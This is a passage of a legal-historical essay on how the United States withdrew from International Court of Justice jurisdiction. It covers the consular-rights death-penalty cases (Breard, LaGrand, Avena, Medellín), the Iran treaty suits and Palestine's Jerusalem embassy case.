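The working group also refused to exclude the use of force. It argued that the United States would be worse off if international law did not restrain force, and that such restraint required access to a court. It added that if a declaration excluded acts of self-defense, the judges would have to hear most of the case before they could tell whether an act was self-defense. A clause that let the United States decide would avoid this problem but bring back the Connally Reservation in another form.

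Ende's draft partly avoids that difficulty. It would exclude disputes arising from American measures connected with armed conflict, whether or not the measures were lawful. The judges could have applied that test to Nicaragua's suit by reading only the application, which described attacks on ports and support for armed rebels. Applying it to a single shooting or the seizure of a building would be harder. The exclusion would not have allowed Iran to defeat the Tehran embassy case, as one objection claimed, because the United States had brought that case under treaties and a reservation in its declaration would not have applied.

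D'Amato chose a middle course, letting the Court state each side's rights and duties in an ongoing conflict but not issue orders. He reasoned that an enforceable judgment could force the Security Council to choose between carrying it out and keeping the peace. Under his text, Nicaragua could not have obtained the May 1984 order against mining its ports, but it could still have obtained a public ruling that the United States had broken the law. The text therefore would not have met the US government's objection to any ruling.

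To answer the complaint about judges, Richard Gardner, a law professor at Columbia University, proposed on the day of Sofaer's testimony that the United States insist on chambers, small panels of the Court's judges that the Statute allows to hear particular cases. The Court's rules let the parties give their views on who should sit. Canada and the United States had used this procedure in the Gulf of Maine case, under a treaty that let them pull out if the Court did not elect the panel they wanted. Two judges objected that the parties were dictating the choice of judges.

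Ende turned the idea into a clause under which either side could demand a chamber only of judges acceptable to both. The parties would have to give their views on at least ten judges. If each approved ten of the fifteen, their lists would share at least five names, enough for a five-judge chamber like the one in the Gulf of Maine case. The Court would still have to agree. Giving each side a veto over judges is also easier to defend when both sides want the case heard.

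### Why none of the drafts took effect

No president has deposited a new declaration. Senate approval would have been hard to get, since the bar association's text assumed that two-thirds of the senators present would have to consent. A new declaration would also have needed the executive branch's support, and Sofaer's letter is the clearest evidence that this was lacking. Better wording could not have persuaded him, because he doubted that the Court would respect any wording.

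The bar association's draft also did not address the main grievance. Nicaragua could still have sued under it, because the draft allowed cases about the use of force and the Security Council had not authorized the American operations. Without the Vandenberg reservation, the Court could also have ruled on Nicaragua's claims under the UN Charter. The clause on matching notice periods might not have prevented the suit either, because the majority in 1984 doubted that Nicaragua could have left on three days' notice. Ende's draft would have prevented Nicaragua from suing under the optional clause, but it would also have excluded the disputes that supporters of the Court most wanted it to decide.

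The government also needed a general declaration less than its critics supposed. In 1988 it proposed that Washington and Moscow accept the Court's rulings on disputes under certain treaties, as the Los Angeles Times' *After Rebuffing World Court, U.S. Calls on Moscow to Accept Rulings* reported. Sofaer, who had defended the exit, described the offer as constructive. Through treaties and special agreements, the United States could choose which subjects the Court could rule on and, in most cases, which countries it would face there. A general declaration would have allowed claims outside those treaties, at the risk of another suit like Nicaragua's.

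## The consular-rights cases and the 2005 withdrawal

After April 1986, other governments could sue the United States only under particular agreements. One was an optional protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, the 1963 treaty on the work of consuls. The protocol had helped the United States win a judgment against Iran in 1980. Between 1998 and 2003, Paraguay, Germany and Mexico used it to sue the United States over nationals on American death rows who had not been told by police that they could contact a consulate. The United States withdrew from the protocol in March 2005, a week after its president had promised to comply with the latest judgment.

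### What Article 36 requires

Under Article 36 of the convention, police who arrest a foreigner must tell that person "without delay" of the right to have their consulate notified. If the prisoner asks, the authorities must notify the consulate, and its staff may then visit and arrange a lawyer. The article's second paragraph lets each country apply its own laws to these rights, provided those laws give full effect to the article's purposes. Much of the later dispute was about that condition.

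The Congressional Research Service's *Vienna Convention on Consular Relations*, a May 2004 report for Congress, explains that a consul may find a better lawyer than the prisoner would otherwise get, and can gather evidence and locate witnesses from the home country. Some of that evidence bears on guilt and some only on the sentence. Sentencing evidence matters a great deal when a jury is choosing between prison and death.

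The United States ratified the convention and the protocol in 1969. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended the convention partly because it believed American law and practice would not have to change. Justice Department rules already required federal agents to inform arrested foreigners of their right to consular notification. But no federal law required state and local police to do so, and the State Department could only send them manuals and pocket cards. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Foreign Nationals and the Death Penalty* cites court records from 1997, when New York City police logged consular notification in four of more than 53,000 arrests of foreigners.

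### The Tehran hostages case

At the 1963 conference in Vienna, the United States wanted the convention itself to let any party take a dispute to the Court. The Soviet Union objected that both sides should have to agree to each case. The delegates settled on a separate, optional protocol, as Quigley recounts in *Vienna Convention on Consular Relations*. They copied this from the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations.

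In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and held its staff hostage, and Iran's government did nothing to free them. Both countries had joined the protocols, so the United States could sue. American lawyers told the Court, among other things, that holding the consuls deprived other Americans in Iran of consular help, and that the consular convention gave rights to those Americans as well as to their government.

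On 24 May 1980 the Court ruled clearly for the United States and ordered Iran to release the hostages. Quigley notes that the judges could rely on the treaty text instead of searching slowly through customary law. Iran did not obey, and it freed the hostages only in January 1981, under a settlement that Algeria mediated.

### How late claims failed in American courts

Criminal courts in the United States generally expect defendants to raise their objections at trial or on the first appeal. Defendants who fail to do so usually lose the objection for good, under a rule called procedural default. Federal courts apply a similar rule when a state prisoner asks for habeas corpus, a review of whether the imprisonment is lawful. They normally refuse to consider a claim that the prisoner did not first present properly to the state courts. An exception applies to prisoners who can show that an outside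 obstacle prevented them from raising the claim and that the error harmed them.

These rules give state courts the first chance to correct their own mistakes, and they allow cases to end. They work badly for Article 36 because a prisoner whom the police never told about the consulate does not know he has anything to object to. Storey points out in *A Tale of Two Realities* that the rules rely on an effective trial lawyer, and that trial lawyers often do not know about the right either. By the time someone mentions the treaty, the deadline has passed, and the state benefits from a delay its own police helped cause.

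### Paraguay and Angel Breard

Virginia police arrested Angel Breard, a Paraguayan, in 1992 and did not tell him that he could contact his consulate. Breard rejected his lawyers' advice to accept a plea offer that would have spared his life, and he told the jury that a satanic curse had made him commit the murder. The court sentenced him to death in 1993. His supporters argued that a consul could have explained how an American jury was likely to react. Breard learned of Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations in 1996, and the federal courts held that he had raised the claim too late.

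Paraguay sued on 3 April 1998, eleven days before Breard was due to be executed. On 9 April the Court unanimously called on the United States to "take all measures at its disposal" to keep him alive until the Court ruled (United Nations, 1998).

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright then asked Virginia's governor to postpone the execution, warning that it could make Americans abroad harder to protect, but the Justice Department urged the US Supreme Court not to stop it. The department's lawyers argued that the government had already done everything it could, because it could try to persuade a state's criminal courts but had no legal power to compel them. This argument is not convincing, because the Supreme Court had the power to order a delay and the federal government argued against one.

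The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 14 April. It held that a country's own procedural rules govern how a treaty applies in its courts, and it doubted that a missed notification could overturn a conviction unless the omission had affected the trial. Virginia executed Breard the same day. Paraguay dropped its case that November, so the International Court of Justice never decided whether the United States had broken the treaty or its order.

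### Germany and the LaGrand brothers

In 1984, an Arizona court sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for murder. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Arizona did not formally inform them of their consular rights until weeks before their executions in 1999, about seventeen years after their arrest.

Germany had known about the LaGrand brothers' cases since 1992. It sued the United States on 2 March 1999, after Karl's execution and a day before Walter's. The next day, the Court ordered a delay of Walter's execution without hearing the United States. Stephen Schwebel, by then the Court's president, did not oppose the order but had strong reservations about the procedure, since Germany could have sued years earlier. The US Supreme Court made the same complaint when it refused Germany's request to enforce the order, and Arizona executed Walter that day,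 3 March.

Unlike Paraguay, Germany kept its case going. The judgment of 27 June 2001, which the Court announced in the International Court of Justice's *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), went against the United States on each main point:

- Arizona's failure to inform the brothers had breached Article 36.
- The article gave rights to the brothers themselves as well as to Germany.
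- American courts had breached its second paragraph by using procedural default to keep the brothers' claims from having any effect.
- The order to delay Walter's execution had been binding, and the United States had not complied with it.

The American lawyers argued that Article 36 created rights only between governments, and that an apology to Germany was enough. Quigley (2009), in *The United States' Withdrawal from International Court of Justice Jurisdiction*, notes that the United States had taken the opposite view of individual rights in its suit against Iran. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had already pointed out the contradiction in 1999.

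The Court criticized how American courts had applied procedural default to the LaGrands, but not the rule itself. For future cases, it required "review and reconsideration" of the conviction and sentence. In response, the State Department wrote to the states encouraging them to consider the convention when deciding whether to grant clemency (a reduction of a sentence by a governor or board), but no court rule changed.

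### Mexico and the Avena judgment

Mexico sued on 9 January 2003 on behalf of 54 of its nationals on death row in nine states, and later reduced the number to 52. In February the Court unanimously ordered the United States not to execute three of them, César Fierro, Roberto Moreno Ramos and Osbaldo Torres, before the final judgment. All three were still alive when the Court delivered its judgment on 31 March 2004. In the two earlier suits, states had executed the prisoners within days or hours of the Court's order.

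The case is named after Carlos Avena, one of the prisoners. *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals (Mexico v. United States of America)* (2004) records the findings, each of which the International Court of Justice adopted by 14 votes to 1.

| Breach | Prisoners |
|---|---|
| Authorities did not inform the prisoner of the consular right without delay | 51 |
| Authorities did not notify the Mexican consulate without delay | 49 |
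| Mexico lost the chance to contact and visit the prisoner in time | 49 |
| Mexico lost the chance to arrange a lawyer in time | 34 |
| American courts had not allowed review of an established violation | 3 |

Those three were Fierro, Moreno Ramos and Torres. In the other cases, the Court thought that American judges might still provide a review.

Mexico wanted the Court to annul the convictions or sentences, wholly or in part. The judges refused and ordered the United States to provide "review and reconsideration" by means of its choice. An American court would have to look at each case again and decide whether the lack of consular help had contributed to the conviction or sentence. The court could not refuse this review on the ground that the prisoner had raised the claim late, but it could conclude that the violation had made no difference and leave the death sentence in place. Clemency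 could supplement this review but was not enough on its own.

The remedy was modest. The Court found no proof of a continuing pattern of violations and accepted the American promise to improve notification as a sufficient guarantee against future ones. It also left the outcome of every case to American judges. But it required state courts to hear claims that their own rules barred. The Congressional Research Service thought it unlikely that all state courts would agree to do so, and advised that Congress might have to amend the 1996 statute that limits federal review of state convictions.

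Oklahoma's courts acted without waiting for Congress. On 13 May 2004 the state's highest criminal court stopped Torres's execution and ordered a hearing on his consular claim. His sentence was commuted to life without parole the same day. In 2005 the court upheld a finding that the violation had harmed him, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Foreign Nationals* (2025).

### Obeying the judgment and leaving the protocol

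In December 2004 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal by José Medellín, one of the 51 prisoners, who was on death row in Texas. On 28 February 2005, before the hearing, President George W. Bush determined in a memorandum to the attorney general that the United States would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision" in the cases of the 51.

On 7 March 2005, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States was withdrawing from the Optional Protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations and would no longer recognize the jurisdiction the protocol gave the Court. The protocol has no exit clause, and lawyers dispute whether a state can leave it at once.

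Reporters asked about the apparent contradiction between the two steps at a State Department briefing on 10 March. Adam Ereli, a spokesman, answered that the United States thought the judgment was wrong but would comply because it had freely accepted the Court's authority in that case. He said it did not want to accept that authority in future cases. This position was consistent, and more law-abiding than the one the government had taken toward Nicaragua in 1986, when it rejected the judgment itself.

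The main reason Ereli gave for the withdrawal was that the United States had never expected the protocol to lead to reviews of domestic criminal cases. He objected to people using "an international court as a court of appeal" from state courts. Darla Jordan, another spokesperson, complained that the Court was in effect supervising the American criminal system. Ereli also noted that about 70 percent of the convention's parties had never joined the protocol, so the United States was joining the majority.

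The claim of surprise is only partly convincing. Article 36 is about people under arrest, so a government that agreed to be sued over it could expect cases about arrests. However, the article does not mention reopening convictions, and the senators who approved the convention had not expected it to change American law. The comparison with a court of appeal is also only partly fair. The Court had refused to overturn any conviction, but its ruling did interfere with the states' rules on when a criminal case is over.

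Critics said the withdrawal would hurt Americans abroad. At the briefing, a reporter reminded Ereli that the protocol had been useful against Iran. He replied that the United States had a working system of justice and should not be compared with Iran in 1979. That reply did not address the criticism. As the Congressional Research Service had pointed out a year earlier, a foreigner on trial in the United States gets a court-appointed lawyer and other constitutional protections, while an American on trial in some other countries does not. The American may therefore need a consul more, but the United States could no longer sue under the protocol if a government kept the consul away. Quigley thought the United States was unlikely to find another basis for such a suit, since it had also given up general jurisdiction in 1985.

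It is hard to judge how much the United States lost by withdrawing. It had sued under the protocol only once in 35 years and could never have used it against the many countries that had not joined. After the withdrawal, other governments still had to respect Americans' rights under Article 36. But if a government seized American consuls again, the United States would probably have to rely on diplomacy alone.

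### Medellín v. Texas

Bush's memorandum gave Medellín a reason to return to the Texas courts, so the US Supreme Court dismissed his appeal to let them rule first. While his new application was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006), which involved foreigners not named in the Avena judgment. It held that states could apply procedural default to claims under Article 36. The justices gave the International Court's contrary reading "respectful consideration" but did not consider it binding. They reasoned that a treaty claim should not get better treatment than basic constitutional claims, which prisoners can lose by raising them late.

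The 51 prisoners could no longer rely on the International Court's interpretation of the treaty, but they could still argue that the United States had to obey a judgment that named them. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals rejected this argument and dismissed Medellín's application, and he went back to the Supreme Court.

Medellín was an unsympathetic test case. He took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993 and confessed within three hours of his arrest. The International Court regards notice within three working days as prompt enough, so even timely notice would probably have brought a consul only after the confession. A Texas judge had already found that the violation did not affect his conviction or punishment. A new review might well have left him on death row, but whether he was entitled to one affected everyone named in the judgment.

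The Supreme Court ruled for Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* on 25 March 2008, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that the Avena judgment bound the United States under international law. But not every treaty can be enforced in American courts. Some become federal law as soon as the United States ratifies them, while others, which lawyers call non-self-executing, have no force in those courts until Congress passes a statute. Medellín needed a treaty of the first kind that made the International Court's judgments enforceable in the United States.

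Roberts found nothing in the treaties that made the Court's judgment binding in American courts. He read the optional protocol as an agreement to let the Court hear cases, which did not require countries to obey its judgments. That duty comes from Article 94(1) of the UN Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with decisions in its cases. Roberts read this as a promise that governments would act in the future, not an instruction to their courts.

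Roberts found support in Article 94(2) of the UN Charter, where the only remedy for noncompliance is an appeal to the Security Council. The president and the Senate knew when they joined the UN that the United States could veto any action there. If American courts had to enforce the Court's judgments automatically, Roberts wrote, "there would be nothing to veto", and the government would lose the option of not complying, which it had meant to keep. He also relied on the rule in Article 59 of the Court's Statute that a judgment binds only the parties, since Mexico was a party and Medellín was not. Medellín's lawyers also had not identified any other country whose courts treated the Court's judgments as binding domestic law.

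The argument from the veto is the weakest of these. Article 94 applies to every UN member, but only five have a veto, so the drafters can hardly have meant the article to give members a general option to disobey the Court. Roberts had better evidence for what American officials had believed. He cited Charles Fahy's testimony to senators in 1946 that states had a moral obligation to comply and that the Security Council was the only means of enforcement.

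Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. He thought Roberts was wrong to look for clear words in a treaty about its effect in domestic courts, and that their absence proved nothing. Countries give effect to treaties in different ways. Britain, for example, almost always needs an act of Parliament. Negotiators from many countries therefore have little reason to write a clause on the subject. Breyer also worried about some 70 other treaties in which the United States had agreed to send disputes to the Court in similar terms. Roberts replied that senators need to know from the text what they are approving, and that under Breyer's test they would have to wait for a judge to decide what effect the treaty had.

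Breyer made a good point about how governments draft treaties, but his approach would have left judges to decide which of the Court's judgments to enforce. He admitted that Congress was unlikely to want automatic enforcement of all of them. Under the majority's rule, Congress can settle the matter in advance. It has done so for investment tribunals' monetary awards, which American courts must enforce like the final judgments of a state court.

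### Why the president could not order Texas to comply

The Bush administration agreed with Texas that the judgment had no automatic force in American courts, but it supported Medellín because it believed the president's memorandum had given the judgment that force. This was a large change from Breard's case ten years earlier, when the government had told the Supreme Court that federal officials could only try to persuade the states.

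Roberts assessed the memorandum under Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 framework. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. The administration argued that by approving the treaties, the Senate had implicitly authorized the president to carry them out. But Roberts reasoned that the Senate had approved treaties that did not change domestic law, so a president who used them to change that law on his own was acting against the Senate's understanding.

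The administration also relied on the long practice of presidents settling claims with foreign governments. Roberts answered that those settlements concerned civil claims, mostly for money. No president had used the power to make state courts reopen final criminal judgments.

Presidents can still comply with the Court in other ways. After the 1984 Gulf of Maine judgment, a federal agency issued a rule that followed the new boundary with Canada, which required no new statute. A judgment is easy to carry out if federal officials already control the matter. But states conduct most criminal trials, and the president can ask them to comply with a judgment but cannot order them to unless Congress acts.

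### The execution and the failed bills

In June 2008 Mexico asked the International Court to interpret the Avena judgment. The withdrawal from the protocol did not prevent this, because Article 60 of the Statute lets the parties to a case ask what a judgment means. On 16 July the Court ordered the United States to prevent the execution of Medellín and four other Mexicans while the request was pending. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August.

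On 19 January 2009 the Court found unanimously that the United States had broken the July order. It also confirmed that the United States still owed the remaining prisoners a review. Mexico had wanted a ruling that American courts had to apply the judgment directly, but the Court held that Avena had not decided this question. The 2009 ruling is therefore consistent with Roberts's view that the United States could choose how to comply, but it also confirms that the United States had to comply.

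Congress could have solved the problem with a short statute. The best-known attempt was the Consular Notification Compliance Act, which Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont introduced in June 2011. It would have let foreigners sentenced to death ask a federal court to review their cases if the authorities had violated their consular rights. The bill went further than the judgment required because it covered all nationalities, but to get relief, prisoners would have had to prove "actual prejudice", meaning that the violation had harmed their defense.

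Humberto Leal, another of the 51, was due to die in Texas that July. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court to delay the execution while Congress considered the bill, as The Washington Times reported in *Texas executes Mexican after court stay rejected*. The justices refused by five votes to four, and Texas executed Leal on 7 July. Congress held hearings on the bill but did not pass it. Other bills to carry out the judgment also failed.

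### What happened to the prisoners

Texas has executed six of the 51 prisoners without giving any of them the review that the Court ordered. When it executed Ramiro Hernández in 2014, a spokesman for the UN human rights office said that the United States was again in breach of international law (UN News, *Execution of Mexican national by US authorities regrettable, says UN rights office*). Several other prisoners have left death row.

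| Prisoner | State | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| José Medellín | Texas | Executed, August 2008 |
| Humberto Leal | Texas | Executed, July 2011 |
| Edgar Tamayo | Texas | Executed, January 2014 |
| Ramiro Hernández | Texas | Executed, April 2014 |
| Rubén Cárdenas | Texas | Executed, November 2017 |
| Roberto Moreno Ramos | Texas | Executed, November 2018 |
| Osbaldo Torres | Oklahoma | Life without parole, 2004 |
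| Vicente Benavides | California | Exonerated, 2018 |
| César Fierro | Texas | Death sentence vacated, 2019; deported to Mexico, 2020 |
| Carlos Avena | California | Life without parole, 2020 |
| Carlos Gutierrez | Nevada | Life without parole, 2023 |

Torres and Gutierrez came closest to getting what the Court had ordered. In 2012 Nevada's supreme court sent Gutierrez's case back for a hearing on whether the lack of consular help had harmed him. In 2020 it upheld the reversal of his death sentence, because the violation had left him with an inadequate defense. Under the Medellín ruling, no one could force a state court to conduct a review, but a state court could still choose to do so under its own law.

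Benavides, Fierro and Avena won under ordinary American law, not the treaty. California's supreme court found that prosecutors had used false forensic evidence against Benavides. In Fierro's case, a Texas court ruled that the jury had been unable to give proper weight to evidence in favor of a lesser sentence. A federal appeals court reversed Avena's death sentence because his trial lawyer had not developed such evidence. Consulates often help to gather it, so the missed notification may have contributed to the lawyer's error.

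Moreno Ramos was one of the three men whom the Court protected by name in February 2003. He was executed fifteen years later. According to Mexico's Foreign Ministry, state and federal courts, including the U.S. Supreme Court, refused to delay the execution during his last week.

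## The 2018 withdrawals after suits by Iran and Palestine

After leaving the consular protocol in 2005, the United States was still party to many treaties that let other governments sue it. One was the Treaty of Amity, Economic Relations, and Consular Rights, which it had signed with Iran in August 1955, when the shah was in power and an American ally. Neither country ended the treaty after the 1979 revolution, and Iran used it to sue over naval attacks, frozen assets and economic sanctions. On 3 October 2018 the United States announced that it would end the treaty and leave the optional protocol on diplomatic relations, which Palestine had used to sue it five days earlier.

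### How a commercial treaty came to cover the use of force

Most of the treaty concerns ordinary business, such as payments, imports and the treatment of each country's companies. Under Article XXI, either country may take a dispute about the treaty to the Court if diplomacy has not settled it. The United States relied on this article in the Tehran hostages case. In Article X, the two countries promise "freedom of commerce and navigation" between their territories. Those words are so broad that a government can describe many hostile acts as interference with commerce.

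Iran made that argument in November 1992 about two American operations during the Iran–Iraq war. The US Navy had attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in October 1987, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker, and again in April 1988, after a mine damaged an American warship. In 1996 the Court held that destroying oil platforms could harm commerce, which gave it jurisdiction over the claim.

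The United States relied on Article XX, which permits measures "necessary to protect" a country's "essential security interests". In the *Oil Platforms* judgment of November 2003, the Court interpreted that exception in light of international law on the use of force. It found that the exception did not cover the attacks because they were not lawful self-defense. But it found that the attacks had not interrupted any trade between Iran and the United States. The platforms that the Navy hit in 1987 were under repair, and by the time of the April 1988 attacks an American embargo had already stopped imports of Iranian oil. The Court therefore rejected Iran's claim. It also rejected an American counterclaim about Iranian attacks on shipping.

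The finding about trade was enough to decide the case, and several judges objected that the Court did not need to discuss self-defense. The United States won, but the Court also ruled that US security interests did not justify the attacks.

Article XX made this possible because it lacks the phrase "it considers", which gives governments more latitude under the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The Court also treated Article XX as a defense on the merits, so the United States could not use it to keep a case from being heard.

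| Iran sued | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 1989 | An American warship's destruction of an Iranian airliner (Iran later added the treaty to its grounds) | Settlement, 1996 |
| November 1992 | Attacks on oil platforms | Claim and counterclaim both failed, 2003 |
| June 2016 | Seizure of Iranian assets | Partial victory for Iran, 2023; compensation undecided |
| July 2018 | Sanctions | Court upheld its jurisdiction, 2021; merits undecided |

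### Certain Iranian Assets

American law lets victims of terrorist attacks sue Iran and collect their damages from Iranian property in the United States. Iran challenged measures including an executive order on Iranian assets and a Supreme Court decision, *Bank Markazi v. Peterson*, that let victims collect from Iran's central bank, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary *Implications for Investor-State Disputes Arising From the ICJ's Judgment* (2023). The bank's claim was the largest in the case. It concerned $1.75 billion in bonds and interest in a Citibank account in New York, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Rejects Iran's Bid to Release Assets Frozen by US*.

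The United States raised five preliminary objections. In February 2019 the Court rejected three and upheld one, ruling that the treaty did not cover Iran's claims about sovereign immunity, the rule that shields a state and its property from other countries' courts. It postponed its decision on the fifth, about whether a central bank counts as a "company" under the treaty.

In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the International Court of Justice held that Iran's central bank was not a "company" under the 1955 Treaty of Amity, so it had no jurisdiction over the claims concerning the bank's $1.75 billion. It found that the United States had breached four provisions of the treaty in its treatment of other Iranian companies and owed Iran compensation. It also rejected the objection that the companies should first have finished their cases in American courts, the argument that had defeated Switzerland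 over Interhandel in 1959.

The treaty had ended by the time of this judgment, but that did not help the United States. According to SABC News, the Court reasoned that the treaty was still in force when the United States froze the assets.

The Court gave the two governments two years to agree on a sum, and they failed. It then asked for written arguments, Iran's by 25 November 2026 and the American reply by 25 August 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *UN court sets deadlines for Iran and US to submit submissions*. The Court is therefore unlikely to fix an amount before late 2027, more than eleven years after Iran sued.

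### The sanctions case and the order of 3 October 2018

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement under which Iran limited its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. He ordered the government to restore the sanctions in two steps. The first, after 6 August, covered financial dealings, metals, carpets, food and passenger aircraft, and the second was due after 4 November. Iran sued on 16 July and asked for provisional measures the same day.

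The American lawyers objected that Iran was really complaining about the nuclear agreement, which has no clause sending disputes to the Court. They also argued that Article XX protected the sanctions, both as security measures and under a separate exception for nuclear materials. According to the International Court of Justice's *The Court indicates provisional measures in order to preserve certain rights claimed* (2018), the judges found that they had prima facie jurisdiction because canceling trade licenses and restricting payments could breach a treaty that promised free trade. They would have to decide later whether an exception applied.

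The International Court of Justice granted only a small part of Iran's requests, which appear in full in its order, *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2018).

| What Iran asked the Court to order | What the Court ordered |
|---|---|
| Suspend all the sanctions announced on 8 May and threaten no more | Remove obstacles to exporting medicines, medical devices, food, farm goods, and aircraft parts and services needed for safety |
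| Let all licensed deals go ahead, including sales and leases of passenger aircraft | Grant licenses and allow payments for those same goods and services |
| Report on compliance within three months | Nothing |
| Assure companies that the United States would comply, and stop discouraging trade with Iran | Nothing |
| Take no other step that might harm Iran's rights under the treaty | Both countries must avoid aggravating the dispute |

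The judges chose these goods because the security exception might defeat some of Iran's claims but was unlikely to defeat those about medicine or airliner safety. Shortages of these goods could also endanger lives, which met the requirement of irreparable harm. The vote was unanimous and included Charles Brower, whom the United States had appointed to the case after the Court's regular American judge stepped aside.

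The order placed little burden on the United States. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pointed out that the country had already assured the Court that Iran could get such goods. The ruling on jurisdiction mattered more, because every judge, including Brower, had accepted that a suit about sanctions could probably proceed under the treaty.

In its final ruling on jurisdiction, *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2021), the International Court of Justice also rejected all of the United States' preliminary objections. One objection was that most of the sanctions affected Iran's trade with other countries, which the treaty did not protect. The Court left that argument for the merits stage, where it could still defeat much of Iran's claim.

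### What Pompeo and Bolton announced

Pompeo responded to the order within hours by announcing the end of the Treaty of Amity, a decision he called "39 years overdue". The treaty required a year's notice, and it ended on 3 October 2019, as Sidley notes.

Later that day, John Bolton, the national security adviser, called the order a defeat for Iran but complained that the Court had let Iran use it "as a forum for propaganda" (*Remarks On the Withdrawal from the Optional Protocol on Dispute Resolution*, 2018). He announced the withdrawal from the optional protocol on diplomatic relations and linked it to Palestine's suit. He also said the government would review every agreement that might still expose the United States to the Court's binding jurisdiction.

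When a reporter asked what paths remained for talks with Iran and the Palestinians, Bolton replied that the decision to withdraw had less to do with them than with a consistent American policy of rejecting the jurisdiction of the Court, which he called "politicized and ineffective". He traced this policy to Ronald Reagan's decisions to end general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction and to leave a bilateral treaty with Nicaragua, and to George W. Bush's withdrawal from the consular protocol.

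Bolton was probably right that the suits were not the main reason for the withdrawals. The government was leaving one treaty over an order it described as a victory, and a protocol over a suit on which the Court had not yet ruled. But he overstated how consistent American policy had been. The United States had kept both agreements through the Reagan and Bush withdrawals, and it continued to defend itself against Iran after 2018. It filed preliminary objections in the sanctions case in August 2019 and its last written pleading by December 2023, whereas it had stopped participating in the Nicaragua case in 1985.

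In 2018 the United States also withdrew before losing either case, unlike in its earlier exits. It had given notice ending its general acceptance a little over ten months after losing the argument over jurisdiction in the Nicaragua case, and had left the consular protocol almost a year after losing to Mexico. The closest precedent is George Shultz's letter of April 1984, in which he tried to withdraw consent three days before Nicaragua sued. But Shultz was trying to stop a particular case, and by October 2018 both suits were already before the Court.

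### Palestine's suit over the Jerusalem embassy

On 6 December 2017 Trump recognized Jerusalem as Israel's capital and announced that the American embassy would move there from Tel Aviv. Palestine, which had joined the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations in 2014, joined its optional protocol in March 2018. The embassy opened in Jerusalem on 14 May, and Palestine sued the United States on 28 September.

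Palestine argued that a diplomatic mission must stand on the territory of the state that receives it, and that Jerusalem's special status meant it was not Israeli territory. It asked the Court to order the United States to end the breach and promise not to repeat it. *Palestine Brings a Case Against the United States* (2019), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, points out that the convention often refers to the "receiving state", but no article specifically requires a mission to be on that state's territory. Palestine therefore had to infer the duty from provisions such as Article 21, under which the receiving state must help a foreign mission find premises "on its territory".

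On 1 May 2018, the United States told the UN that Palestine was not a state and so could not join the protocol, and that it would not consider itself to be in a treaty relationship with Palestine. The statement appears in the Dutch government's record of the protocol, the Verdragenbank's *Facultatief Protocol bij het Verdrag van Wenen inzake diplomatiek verkeer*. Palestine answered that the UN General Assembly had recognized it as a non-member observer state in November 2012. After Palestine sued, the United States repeated its objection to the Court and asked it to drop the case.

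The objection contains two arguments. If Palestine is not a state, it cannot be a party to any case before the Court. Even if Palestine is a state, the United States could argue that a treaty does not apply between two parties when one has refused from the start to deal with the other. Lawyers disagree about the effect of such refusals, which Arab governments have often made about Israel when joining treaties. But if a refusal always stopped a treaty from applying between the two parties, a government could choose its opponents under any treaty with a jurisdiction clause by declining to recognize the others.

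Israel's absence from the case was another obstacle. Under a rule from the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954, the Court will not decide a dispute if it would first have to rule on the rights of a state that has not consented. The international lawyer Marko Milanović thought this rule blocked the suit, because the Court would have to decide whether Israel had rights over Jerusalem. Alina Miron, also an international lawyer, replied that the rule might not apply, since Palestine could point out that the UN Security Council had already declared Israel's attempts to change the city's status invalid and had called on governments in 1980 to remove their missions from it. Those decisions help Palestine's argument, but the Court would still have to rule on Israel's territory to decide in Palestine's favor.

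The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 12 October 2018, after Palestine had filed this case, so the withdrawal did not affect it. If the objection to Palestine's statehood was sound, the United States could defeat the suit without leaving the protocol. The withdrawal could only prevent new suits by Palestine or any other party to the protocol.

### Did the exits gain anything?

Two former State Department lawyers criticized the decisions that week on the website Lawfare. In *Walking Away from the World Court*, Anderson (2018) argued that the United States was likely to win both cases on the merits and that leaving did not improve its chances, since both cases would continue. He concluded that Bolton was mainly using the suits as political cover for a broader policy. John Bellinger, once the department's legal adviser, thought neither suit was threatening enough to justify such a dramatic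 response. Anderson reports that Bellinger also warned that the United States had given up a way to protect its diplomats in a future crisis.

When a reporter suggested that the government was closing doors, Bolton replied that these were doors "that shouldn't be opened to politicized abuse". He also stressed that the United States remained in the main convention on diplomatic relations and expected others to obey it. In other words, he thought the risk of being sued outweighed the chance to sue. The American record gives some support to this view, since the United States had last brought a case to the Court in 1987, against Italy.

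Anderson did not think the loss of the protocol would change much from day to day. Governments rarely go to the Court over the treatment of diplomats, because they can negotiate or expel the other side's diplomats, and most parties to the convention never joined the protocol. He was more concerned that the United States would lose influence. It had usually had a judge on the Court, but no rule guaranteed this, and other governments might be less willing to elect an American if Washington kept withdrawing from the Court's jurisdiction. He also thought the United States would want international rules to restrain China and Russia as it competed with them.

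His argument is strongest on the protocol. Palestine's suit was weak, and the withdrawal did not stop it. Withdrawing protected the United States from similar suits in future, but it also ended the country's right to sue any other party under the protocol.

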